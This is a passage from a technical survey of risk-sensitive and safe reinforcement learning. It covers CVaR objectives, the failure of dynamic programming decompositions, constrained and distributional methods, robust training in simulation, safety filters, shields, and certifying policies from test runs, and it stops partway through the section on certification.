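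Delage and Mannor proved the percentile problem NP-hard for general uncertainty in the parameters. They found an approximation for transition probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, the usual choice when a designer learns them by counting transitions. It maximizes the expected return under the average model plus a correction for the spread of the models. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting policy is within order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N^*}$ of the best percentile, where $N^*$ is the smallest number of observations for any state-action pair.

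But the approximate objective does not contain ε, so the designer gets the same policy for ε = 10% and ε = 0.1%. Only the error bound changes, by a factor of 10. The method works when there is so much data that the models still consistent with it hardly differ, and a percentile criterion matters least in that case.

### From percentiles to averages of the tail

Later work on risk in reinforcement learning mostly concerns the randomness within one model, and it largely uses CVaR rather than percentiles. A percentile ignores how bad the excluded cases are, and optimizing it can discourage spreading a risk. Suppose a machine has a 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. Its 95% VaR, the 95th percentile of cost, is 0. If the owner splits the work between two such machines that fail independently, with each breakdown costing 50, the chance of at least one breakdown is 7.8%, so the VaR rises to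 50. The CVaR, the average cost over the worst 5% of cases, falls from 80 to 51.6.

CVaR is also easier to optimize than VaR. Its variational formula, the minimum over $s$ of $s + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}E[\max(Z-s,0)]$, contains only an ordinary expectation and one extra variable, and the expression being minimized is jointly convex in $s$ and the design whenever the cost is convex in the design. VaR has no such form. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint, since VaR never exceeds CVaR. If the worst 5% of costs average at most 10, the cost exceeds 10 in at most 5% of cases. A chance constraint does not imply a limit on CVaR, because losses beyond the threshold can be of any size.

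Like entropic risk, CVaR equals a worst-case expected cost over altered probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\xi\big\{E[\xi Z] : 0 \le \xi \le 1/\alpha,\; E[\xi]=1\big\}.$$

An opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight ξ of at most $1/\alpha$. To see why this gives CVaR, take any permitted weights and any number $s$. Because the weights average 1,

$$E[\xi Z] = s + E[\xi(Z-s)] \le s + \tfrac1\alpha E[\max(Z-s,0)].$$

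So no choice of weights can make the weighted average cost exceed the CVaR. The opponent reaches the CVaR by giving weight $1/\alpha$ to costs above the VaR, 0 to costs below it, and the remaining weight to costs equal to the VaR.

For the breakdown with a probability of 1% and a cost of 100, the opponent at α = 5% raises the probability to 20%, which gives a CVaR of 20. Entropic risk at θ = 0.05 raised it to 60%. Under CVaR, the designer knows in advance that the opponent can't make any outcome more than 20 times as likely, whatever it costs. An outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays impossible, as with relative entropy.

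### A plan that its owner would abandon

In a problem with several steps, it matters when the decision maker applies the risk measure. A static objective applies it once, at the start, to the total cost. In lecture slides, Delage says this approach is easy to interpret but may be dynamically inconsistent.

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of developing a fault, which immediately costs 10. If it does, the owner can either replace a part for 30 or keep running the machine with a 10% chance of a breakdown that costs 200. The owner wants to minimize the CVaR, the average cost over the worst 10% of cases.

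Before the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those with a fault. In those cases, keeping the machine running costs 10 plus an average of 20, so the CVaR is 30. Replacing the part gives a CVaR of 40, so the owner plans to keep a faulty machine running.

Now suppose the fault occurs and the owner applies the same criterion to the remaining costs. The worst 10% of outcomes are now all breakdowns, so keeping the machine running has a CVaR of 200, while replacement has one of 30. The owner therefore replaces the part after all, despite having learned nothing about the machine except that the fault occurred, which the plan already covered. Under the original objective, reconsidering in this way gives 40 instead of 30.

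One remedy is to build the objective from one-step risk measures, as in *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018). The owner first computes the CVaR after the fault, then the CVaR of that result at the start. Plans are then consistent and dynamic programming works, but the result is harder to interpret. In this example, keeping the machine running has a nested CVaR of 210, the cost of the worst tenth of the worst tenth of cases. After six steps, the criterion may depend on outcomes with a probability of one in a million, although the designer asked only for the worst 10%.

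### Carrying the risk level along

The other remedy is to keep the static objective and specify how cautious the program should be in each state. The owner of the faulty machine should stop guarding against the tail once the fault has occurred, because the fault already accounts for the worst 10% of outcomes in the original criterion.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, gave this approach an algorithm and showed that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a budget. An opponent can multiply the transition probabilities by different factors at each step, but the product of these factors along any path can be at most $1/\alpha$. At α = 5% this limit is 20, so the opponent can double the probabilities of four successive transitions, for a product of 16, but not a fifth. In a rectangular robust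 MDP, by contrast, the opponent's limits apply to each step separately.

The risk level $y$ records what is left of the budget. If $V(s,y)$ is the lowest CVaR at level $y$ of the costs from state $s$ onward, the proposed recursion is

$$V(s,y) = \min_a\Big\{c(s,a) + \gamma\max_\xi\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where the weights ξ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average 1. In the example, the opponent multiplies the probability of a fault by 10, so the level after a fault is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At level 1 the CVaR is the mean, and the owner keeps running, as planned.

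Other algorithms track the accumulated cost, which generally has no upper limit, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1 and can be covered with a finite grid. Chow and colleagues proposed an approximate value-iteration method with error guarantees, and many researchers built on it, including a group working on motion planning for automated vehicles.

### Why the recursion can fail

Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the recursion can miss the best policy no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has a single decision and uses rewards, so CVaR at α = 50% is the average of the lowest half of outcomes.

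A program starts in one of two states with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the program can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the lowest half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the lowest half contains the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and rewards of 10, with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the recursion returns 4.

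The following table gives the reweighted value for several choices by the opponent, who decides how much probability to put on state 1.

| Probability of state 1 after reweighting | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all choices | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A real policy has to fix its action before the opponent chooses its weights. If it picks the safe action, the opponent puts all the weight on state 1 and brings the value down to 0. The recursion lets the program choose its action after seeing the weights, so if the opponent did the same here, the program would switch to the gamble, which at risk level 1 is worth its mean of 40. The opponent therefore does best with a probability of 0.6, and the reported value is 4. At that probability, the recursion rates the gamble and the safe action as equal,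 although their true CVaRs differ by 14.

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed in 2016 that the recursion does give the right CVaR for a policy whose actions don't depend on the opponent's weights. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier researchers overlooked the failure. They also found a similar recursion for VaR that is correct, because the VaR formula has a maximum over risk levels where CVaR has a minimum, and that maximum can be swapped with the maximization over policies.

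Entropic value at risk is the lowest value over θ of the bound $\rho_\theta(Z) + \log(1/\alpha)/\theta$ from the section on exponential costs. They showed that a published recursion for this measure is wrong even for a fixed policy. The error does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, studied policies that choose actions according to the state and the current risk level. For such a policy, the value computed by the dual recursion is never below the true CVaR of the reward, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy of this form is optimal for every starting risk level, because different starting levels require conflicting actions. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy for every risk level from one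 training run, which had been the method's appeal. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

### Following the gradient of the tail

A program can also improve a policy directly, without recursion. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a sampling method of this kind for CVaR in 2015. Let φ be the policy's adjustable parameters. The basic form of the method repeats four steps.

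1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy. For each episode $i$, record the total cost $Z_i$ and the score $g_i = \sum_t\nabla_\varphi\log\pi_\varphi(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction in which a small change in φ makes the actions of that episode more likely.
2. Sort the costs and let ν be the level that a fraction α of them exceed.
3. Compute the gradient estimate

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_i\,\max(Z_i-\nu,\,0).$$

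4. Move φ a small step in the opposite direction.

The estimate follows from the variational formula. At the best value of $s$, which is the VaR, a small change in $s$ has no first-order effect on the objective, so the program can treat $s$ as fixed and differentiate only the expectation. The derivative of an expectation over episodes is the average of the quantity times the score. The transition probabilities don't depend on φ, so they drop out of the score, and the program can compute the estimate without a model of the system.

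Estimating tail risk requires many samples. With α = 5%, only 50 of 1,000 episodes contribute to the estimate. If a batch contains no severe failures, the update does not account for that risk at all.

Training can also stall at the start. Suppose success costs 0, failure costs 100 and an untrained policy fails 30% of the time. All of the worst 5% of episodes then cost exactly 100, ν is 100, and the estimated gradient is zero. More samples wouldn't help, because the CVaR is 100 for every policy that fails more than 5% of the time. The objective therefore has the same value for a policy that fails 30% of the time as for one that fails 10% of the time. A designer could train on the mean cost first, or start with a larger α and reduce it gradually.

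### Tail risk as a constraint

Often the designer wants good average performance and a limit on the tail. Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Lucas Janson and Marco Pavone treated this problem in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, which appeared in 2018 after circulating for more than two years. Their program minimizes the expected cost $E[Z]$ while keeping the CVaR of a second cost $D$, such as damage, at or below a limit β. They add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

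$$E[Z] + \lambda\Big(\nu + \tfrac1\alpha E[\max(D-\nu,0)] - \beta\Big).$$

The program adjusts ν, the policy and λ at different speeds. It moves ν fastest, toward the VaR of $D$, and the policy more slowly, along the gradient of the whole expression. It changes λ slowest, raising it while the estimated CVaR exceeds β and lowering it otherwise, though never below zero. If β is 10, the estimated CVaR is 12 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.02. The convergence proof relies on the different speeds, because they keep the slower quantities nearly constant while a faster one adjusts.

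For a chance constraint, the program replaces the bracket with $\Pr\{D \ge \beta\} - \varepsilon$. A probability is an expected value, so the ordinary policy gradient applies. But the gradient estimate uses only whether $D$ reached β in each episode, so a near miss counts the same as a run far below β. CVaR, by contrast, uses the size of each excess.

The algorithms are guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal policy only in the limit of training. During training, the policy can violate the constraint because λ rises only in response to violations. The policy may still violate the constraint when training stops after finitely many episodes, so the designer needs to run new tests on the finished policy.

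### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Distributional reinforcement learning approximates the whole distribution of future cost, not just its expected value as ordinary Q-learning does, so a program can compute percentiles and tail averages. A common version learns a fixed number of quantiles.

To learn the 95% quantile, the program raises its estimate by 0.95 of a small increment whenever a sampled cost is higher than the estimate, and lowers it by 0.05 of that increment whenever one is lower. The two adjustments balance when 5% of the costs are higher. Since the program can't observe the full future cost after one time step, it replaces the sampled cost with the cost of that step plus the discounted quantiles already stored for the next state.

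A finite set of quantiles can miss rare losses. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at 98.4%. For the machine with a 1% chance of a breakdown that costs 100, all 32 quantiles are therefore 0, and the CVaR estimated from their average is 0 instead of 20. The distribution also describes only randomness in the training environment, unless the designer varies the environment's parameters.

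Knowing the distribution also does not solve the problem of inconsistent plans. A program that picks the action with the lowest 10% CVaR in every state would replace the part in the faulty machine, which is the change of plan that raised the original CVaR from 30 to 40.

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for safety violations to quantile learning. Their training loss is a weighted sum of the usual quantile error and a term that grows when the CVaR of recorded violation costs exceeds a threshold. Because a batch from memory contains few severe violations, they smooth the recorded costs into a continuous distribution before computing the CVaR.

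The experiments used a simulated two-wheeled robot that has to reach as many goals as possible while avoiding 10 obstacles and 10 restricted regions, in new random positions each episode. Each algorithm ran for 100 test episodes, 20 for each of five random seeds.

| Algorithm | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile learning alone | 239 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| With a penalty on the mean violation cost | 329 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
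| With a penalty on CVaR | 448 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The CVaR version reached 87% more goals than quantile learning alone and 36% more than the version with a penalty on the mean. But the average violation costs barely differ, so the table shows better performance at about the same level of safety. According to the paper's abstract, the method leads to fewer collisions, but the table doesn't include collisions. It also omits the tail of the violation costs in testing, which the CVaR penalty was supposed to reduce.

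It is also unclear how the penalty produces the gain. As Enwerem and colleagues write the loss, the penalty depends on costs already stored in memory and not on the network's outputs, so it contributes no gradient to training. The two risk-averse versions in their results have identical figures in every column, which would be surprising if the risk level affected learning. Their convergence theorem doesn't resolve this, because it concerns an idealized update that replaces the future cost with the CVaR of violation costs, while the algorithm they ran computes its targets from the mean of the learned quantiles.

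## Training policies that rarely fail, 2016 to 2026

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training it can take tens of thousands of episodes, so researchers usually do most of the training in a simulator, where a fall can't damage the robot. But the network can learn to rely on details of the simulator that don't match the real robot. To make failures rare, researchers vary the simulator during training, limit the probability of failure in the training objective, or add a filter that overrides dangerous actions.

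### Training on many simulated robots

Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, for every training episode. The policy doesn't observe them, so it has to act well across their whole range. To train the cruise control this way, an engineer would give the car a new mass on every simulated trip.

Domain randomisation, like the scenario approach, uses randomly drawn plants to design a controller, but the scenario approach's sample-size theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem covers the exact optimum of a convex program subject to every sampled constraint. Domain randomisation maximises an average return, the problem isn't convex in the network's weights, and training stops at whatever policy it has reached. Even if the theorem applied, a network with 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 3 outputs has about 5,200 adjustable parameters,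 for which the simple rule of Campi and colleagues requires about 208,000 scenarios at ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

An average also lets good results on most robots offset falls on a few. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) therefore trains on the worst cases. Each iteration of the algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters from an assumed distribution.
2. Run one episode with the current policy on each of the 240 simulated robots.
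3. Keep the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns. At α = 0.1, that leaves 24.
4. Update the policy with one step of an ordinary policy-gradient method, using only those episodes.

With α = 1 the algorithm keeps every episode, which is plain domain randomisation. With a smaller α it approximately maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α. Rajeswaran and colleagues define that fraction over robots, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, so an episode's rank depends on its starting state as well as on the robot. For example, an unlucky start can put an episode on an easy robot in the worst fraction.

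Starting with a small α made learning unstable. The researchers suggest that penalising poor episodes so heavily keeps the program from exploring enough to find good ones. They used α = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the smaller value for the next 100.

Their main test used a simulated hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible. Its torso mass varied from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. They tested the finished policies on a grid of parameter values.

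| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| Random robots, α = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Random robots, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Random robots, α = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Random robots, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Random robots, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

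Most of the improvement in the mean return came from simply varying the robot during training. Reducing α from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2500 roughly corresponds to an episode without a fall. By that standard, the policy trained on the average return fell in more than a quarter of the tests, and the policy trained at α = 0.1 fell in between 5% and 10% of them. Reducing α further to 0.05 lowered the mean again without clearly improving the tail, possibly because each update then used only 12 episodes.

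These figures are shares of a test grid, so they don't estimate the violation probability under the training distribution, and EPOpt has no theorem that bounds that probability. A robot that falls in more than 5% of tests is still far from reliable.

In another experiment, every training robot had a torso mass of 6 and only the other parameters varied. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than one trained with varying masses. Policies trained on a single robot had failed at even slightly different masses. Varying some parameters can therefore protect against an error in a parameter that was held fixed, but we can't tell from this experiment which other errors this would cover.

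The assumed distribution of parameters may also be far from the truth. The program corrects it by running an episode on the target robot, giving more weight to the parameter values that best fit the observed motion, and training again. In a test where the true mass and friction were far from the values first assumed likely, the hopper moved without falling after five such episodes and had a good policy after 11. Training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. But the target was also a simulation, and the search over parameter values takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters.

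### Training against an opponent

Designers can't list every way in which a simulator differs from reality, so Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat model errors as extra forces, an idea they take from H-infinity control. They train a second network, the adversary, which pushes the simulated robot at preselected points, such as its feet. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. They train the policy against a fixed adversary for some iterations, then the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeat.

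The adversaries learned sensible attacks. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

An adversary's force can reproduce the effect of a wrong parameter only if it is strong enough. If the simulated car weighs 2000 kg and the real one 1000 kg, the same net force accelerates the real car twice as fast. To match this in the simulator, the adversary must add a force equal to the net force already on the car. An adversary limited to 500 newtons can do so only while that net force is at most 500 newtons.

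Pinto and colleagues compare the force limit to the fraction α in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the policy train on worse outcomes. The comparison is loose because the opponent in CVaR can make an outcome at most 1/α times as likely as before, whereas this adversary can choose any push within the force limit, however rare. Adversarial training is therefore closer to worst-case design than to training on the tail of a distribution.

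The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. When they changed the robots' mass or friction after training, the policies trained with an adversary generally kept higher average returns than those trained without one. The paper also reports that adversarial training improved performance without any disturbance. This is true of the average return over the 50 policies on the four harder tasks, but not of the best policy on every task. The best return rose by 7% on a two-legged runner and 8% on a walker, stayed the same on the pole-balancing task, and fell slightly on a swimmer and a hopper. These results are not directly comparable with EPOpt's because the two groups used different hoppers and tests.

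Game theory guarantees that the idealised version of this contest has an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy, but alternating training may not find it. For example, in a game where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, players who take turns choosing their best reply will cycle forever.

Pinto and colleagues found that very strong adversaries make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong one can always prevent the policy from doing its task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later work in which training was unstable even for linear plants with quadratic costs, which control theory can solve exactly. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial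 Training*, argue that training against an adversary can also make policies too conservative. Their adversary creates situations that are difficult but solvable, because its objective is no longer only to make the policy fail. They also account for the adversary's response when updating the policy. They report more stable training and better robustness in robot control and highway merging.

### Limiting the chance of a failed episode

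Neither method lets the designer ask for a particular failure rate. To do that, the designer can define a safe set of states and require

$$\max_\pi\; E[G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\{s_t \text{ is safe for all } t = 0, \dots, T\} \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

This is a chance constraint on the whole episode, which is much stricter than the same limit on each step. A robot with an independent 0.1% chance of failure at each step has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps. To keep the chance of failure in a 1,000-step episode to 1%, the limit per step would have to be about 0.001%.

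As with the cars that fail on some trips, the result depends on whether failures are independent. If the same failure rate per step comes entirely from a permanent defect in one robot in a thousand, only 0.1% of episodes fail.

The usual way to train under such a constraint is the multiplier (or Lagrangian) method from the previous section, which raises the penalty λ while too many episodes fail. Santiago Paternain and colleagues, among others, have used it. The program can treat the probability of failure like an ordinary cost by assigning a cost of 1 when an episode first leaves the safe set and 0 afterwards.

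Small changes in how failures are counted alter what the constraint means. If every unsafe step counts as a failure, an episode with 50 unsafe steps counts as 50 failures, so the limit is stricter than the designer intended. Discounting loosens the limit, because failures late in a long episode then add little to the total.

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object to limits on expected total cost because such limits spread the danger of one state over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep its distance from other cars at every moment, and a good average distance doesn't make up for a collision. Charging a cost only at the first exit from the safe set avoids this problem but still allows a fraction ε of episodes to fail.

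Rare failures also make λ hard to adjust. With ε = 0.1% and 100 episodes per update, a policy that exactly meets the limit produces no failures in 90% of updates. Each of these updates lowers λ a little, and an occasional failure then raises it much more. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods often work well in experiments but can't provably guarantee safety at any given time during training.

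### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action the learned policy proposes before the system carries it out. If the action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes.

Many filters rely on a barrier function $h(x)$, a measure of the safety margin that is zero or positive only in safe states. For a car that must stay below 33 m/s, a simple candidate is $h = 33 - v$. If $x^+$ is the next state, the filter accepts an action when

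$$E[h(x^+)] \ge a\,h(x) + b,$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ at least 0. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, a car with a margin of 3 m/s may choose any force that leaves an expected margin of at least 2.9. At the limit itself, it must expect to regain a margin of 0.5. The car can therefore approach the limit only gradually.

An expected margin can hide a rare disaster. Imagine an action that leaves a margin of 4 with probability 99% and overshoots the limit by 20 with probability 1%. The expected margin is 3.76, so the action passes. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, replace the expectation with entropic risk:

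$$-\rho_\theta\big(-h(x^+)\big) \ge a\,h(x) + b.$$

At θ = 0.5 the left-hand side is −10.8 for this action, and the filter rejects it.

The exponential also gives a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. The system can leave only if $h(x^+)$ is negative, and then $e^{-\theta h(x^+)}$ is greater than 1. By the same argument as for the tail bound on entropic risk,

$$\Pr\{h(x^+) < 0\} \le E\big[e^{-\theta h(x^+)}\big] \le e^{-\theta(a h(x) + b)}.$$

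From any state with a margin of at least zero, the system therefore stays safe for one more step with probability at least $1 - e^{-\theta b}$. Multiplying over $K$ steps from a starting state $x_0$, Lederer and colleagues bound the violation probability by

$$\varepsilon_K = 1 - \big(1 - e^{-\theta(a h(x_0)+b)}\big)\big(1 - e^{-\theta b}\big)^{K-1}.$$

To keep this below 1% for 500 steps, θb has to be about 10.8.

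The multiplication is valid for noise that is independent from step to step. Lederer and colleagues also want to cover an unknown model, and they average over a known distribution of possible models at every step. But a car's unknown mass stays the same for the whole trip and affects which states the car reaches. In an extreme case, there are 100 equally likely models. Under model 1 the system first moves to state 1, under model 2 to state 2, and so on, and each state is dangerous only under the model with the same number. Averaged over all models, each state has a 1% chance of failure, so the condition can hold everywhere, yet every episode fails at its second step. The proof therefore needs an extra assumption for model errors that persist.

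The filter is for several agents that know one another's states but not one another's next actions. Each agent first looks for an action that satisfies the condition even if the others act in the worst possible way. If one agent finds such an action, the condition holds for the whole group. An agent that finds none stays close to a policy already known to be safe. The condition also holds if every agent does this.

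In one experiment, two agents had to pull a mass on springs to position 1.75 without the mass or either agent passing position 2. The unfiltered policy overshot and often broke the limit, while the filter slowed the agents down and mostly kept them within it. In another experiment, groups of two to four agents had to avoid collisions. Greater risk aversion reduced the average number of violations over ten runs, and only the group of four followed its targets less accurately as a result.

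The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the researchers set $b$ to 0. The bound $\varepsilon_K$ is then 100% for every run longer than one step. Even for a single step, the settings in the spring experiment give a bound of at least 61%.

The filter also depends on a learned critic. Lederer and colleagues define the margin as a threshold minus a safe policy's expected discounted cost, which a neural network estimates from simulated episodes. The theorem requires the condition to hold at every state inside the boundary, which a finite number of training samples can't establish without further assumptions. A later section covers bounds for barrier functions learned from samples. In use, the filter estimates the exponential average from only five samples. An outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from about 95% of such five-sample sets, and when it is missing, even a very large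 θ can't make the estimate account for it.

### Shields with a failure budget

A shield filters a policy's choices, allowing only those for which it can guarantee that a requirement is met. Earlier probabilistic shields needed exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct one from samples of an unknown MDP, provided finitely many states are enough to describe safety.

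Counting how often each action leads from one state to another gives a confidence interval for each transition probability. These are the binomial intervals that Ryan and Stengel used for the probability of instability. Together they define a robust MDP, a set of MDPs that contains the true one with a chosen confidence. With 100 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have at most a 0.05% chance of missing the true value. If a slip into a dangerous state never occurs in 20 trials, the upper limit on its probability is still 34%. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the limit is 0.8%.

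A computer then calculates, for every state, an upper bound on the probability of failure under the best available policy and the worst transition probabilities within the intervals. The shield uses these bounds to manage a budget, which starts at the permitted failure probability. After each action, every possible next state gets its own budget, which must be at least that state's bound. The worst-case average of the new budgets can't exceed the old one.

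For example, a robot with a budget of 5% might have a shortcut that leads onto ice with a probability between 5% and 15%. If the bound on ice is 20%, the worst-case average is 15% × 20% = 3%, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot takes it and doesn't end up on the ice, it can keep a budget of about 2.4% for later risks. If the bound on ice is 40%, the shortcut would need a budget of 6%, so the shield lets the robot take it with a probability of at most 5/6, provided that the alternative is completely safe.

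The budget makes the guarantee easy to prove. A failed state has a bound of 1, so its budget is also 1. The probability of having failed by any time is therefore at most the average budget at that time, which never exceeds the initial budget. This means the guarantee covers the whole episode and holds during training, whatever the learning algorithm does within the shield. It has the same nested form as a scenario guarantee, with one number for the probability of failure and another for the confidence that the intervals are right.

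The shield is also close to the least restrictive one possible. Under some technical conditions, for every policy that is safe throughout the robust MDP, the shield permits a policy with almost the same return. The loss compared with the best safe policy for the true MDP shrinks as more samples narrow the intervals.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with two versions of each and up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the robust shields gave low returns, and for one version of Pacman they couldn't construct a shield. With more samples, returns approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields built by taking the observed frequencies as exact often gave high returns but frequently missed the required level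 at small and moderate sample sizes.

The measured safety levels are rough because each one rests on 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Even if none of the 45 episodes failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence. The evidence that failures are rare comes mainly from the theorem and depends on its assumptions. Samples alone cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do. The samples must also come from the system in use. If they come from a simulator that differs from it, the stated confidence applies only to the simulator.

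### Learning an emergency controller

Lin and colleagues' method doesn't require transition probabilities or a sampled model in advance. It divides control between a regular controller, which minimises an average cost, and an emergency controller, which is designed to keep the system in the safe set for as long as possible.

For fixed policies, the probability of still being safe after $n$ steps eventually shrinks by a constant factor Λ per step. If the chance of leaving is 0.1% in every safe state, Λ is 0.999. Let $d(s)$ be the probability that the next state is safe. We can write the probability of surviving $n$ steps as

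$$\Pr\{\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}\} = E^*\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log d(s_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $E^*$ averages over a process that always moves to a safe state, with the original probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Maximising Λ is therefore a risk-sensitive problem with $\log d$ as the reward.

This lets the program use a version of Borkar's Q-learning for exponential costs. The update doesn't require $d$, because an unsafe next state contributes zero to it. The emergency controller picks the action with the best survival value under the worst regular action. The regular controller learns more slowly, so it can treat the emergency controller as nearly fixed, and it gives more weight to transitions with good prospects of survival.

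Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency values converge with probability one under conditions that include the safe states being connected under every policy and the program continuing to try every combination of actions. If some emergency policy keeps the system in the safe set whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy also keeps it there. The theorem doesn't cover exploration during training or a policy that stops learning after finitely many steps. If no perfectly safe policy exists, Λ is below 1, and the system eventually leaves the safe set however well the controller has learned.

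The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with three hazards and on a simplified car task with 169 safe states. In both, the learned policies had a violation probability of exactly zero within 60 decisions. The researchers computed this probability from the known test model rather than estimating it from sampled episodes. Two earlier methods, given the same actions, had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

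However, both tests contain an emergency action that blocks every move into a hazard, so the program only had to learn to choose that action. On the grid, this action lowers the chance of moving in the intended direction from 70% to 60%, which makes trips longer. The car task also violates the connectedness condition, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

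## Certifying a trained policy from test runs, 2018 to 2026

Lin and colleagues could compute the exact violation probability of their policies because they had a complete model of the test system. For most trained policies, a designer has only test runs, and the next environment will differ from the ones tested. In the car example, mass varies between cars and gusts vary between trips, so the tests have to sample both.

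Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors published an early guarantee of this kind in 2018, called PAC-Bayes control. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes the nested guarantee with ε and δ. Their method trains a probability distribution $P$ over policies and draws a policy from it for use. Before looking at the training environments, the designer fixes a first guess $P_0$, the prior. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the designer has $N$ independent environments, then with probability at least 1 − δ every choice of $P$ satisfies

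$$\text{expected cost} \;\le\; \text{observed cost} + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The relative entropy $D$ widens the margin to account for the data's influence on the choice of policy. If the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 policies and training selects one of them, $D$ is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is then 0.088, compared with 0.066 if training leaves the prior unchanged.

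The designer can use the same environments for training and for the bound, without holding any back. Majumdar and co-authors trained policies to minimise the bound itself, and applied the method to simulated grasping and to a small drone flying between obstacles. With a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the bound limits the probability of a collision in a new environment. But for a large neural network, training can move $P$ far from the prior. At $D = 2000$ the margin in this example exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

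### Unknown environments from an unknown distribution

A designer can avoid this penalty by testing the finished policy in fresh environments, because those environments did not influence the policy. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses this approach for environments with finitely many states, in which hidden parameters such as the wind determine the transition probabilities. The designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the distribution of the parameters.

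One study divides 600 sampled environments into 300 for training and 300 for verification. In each verification environment, it counts transitions to build an interval MDP, the same type of robust MDP that underlies the sampled shields. It then computes the policy's lowest performance over all transition probabilities within the intervals, which is, with 99.99% confidence, a lower bound on the policy's real performance in that environment.

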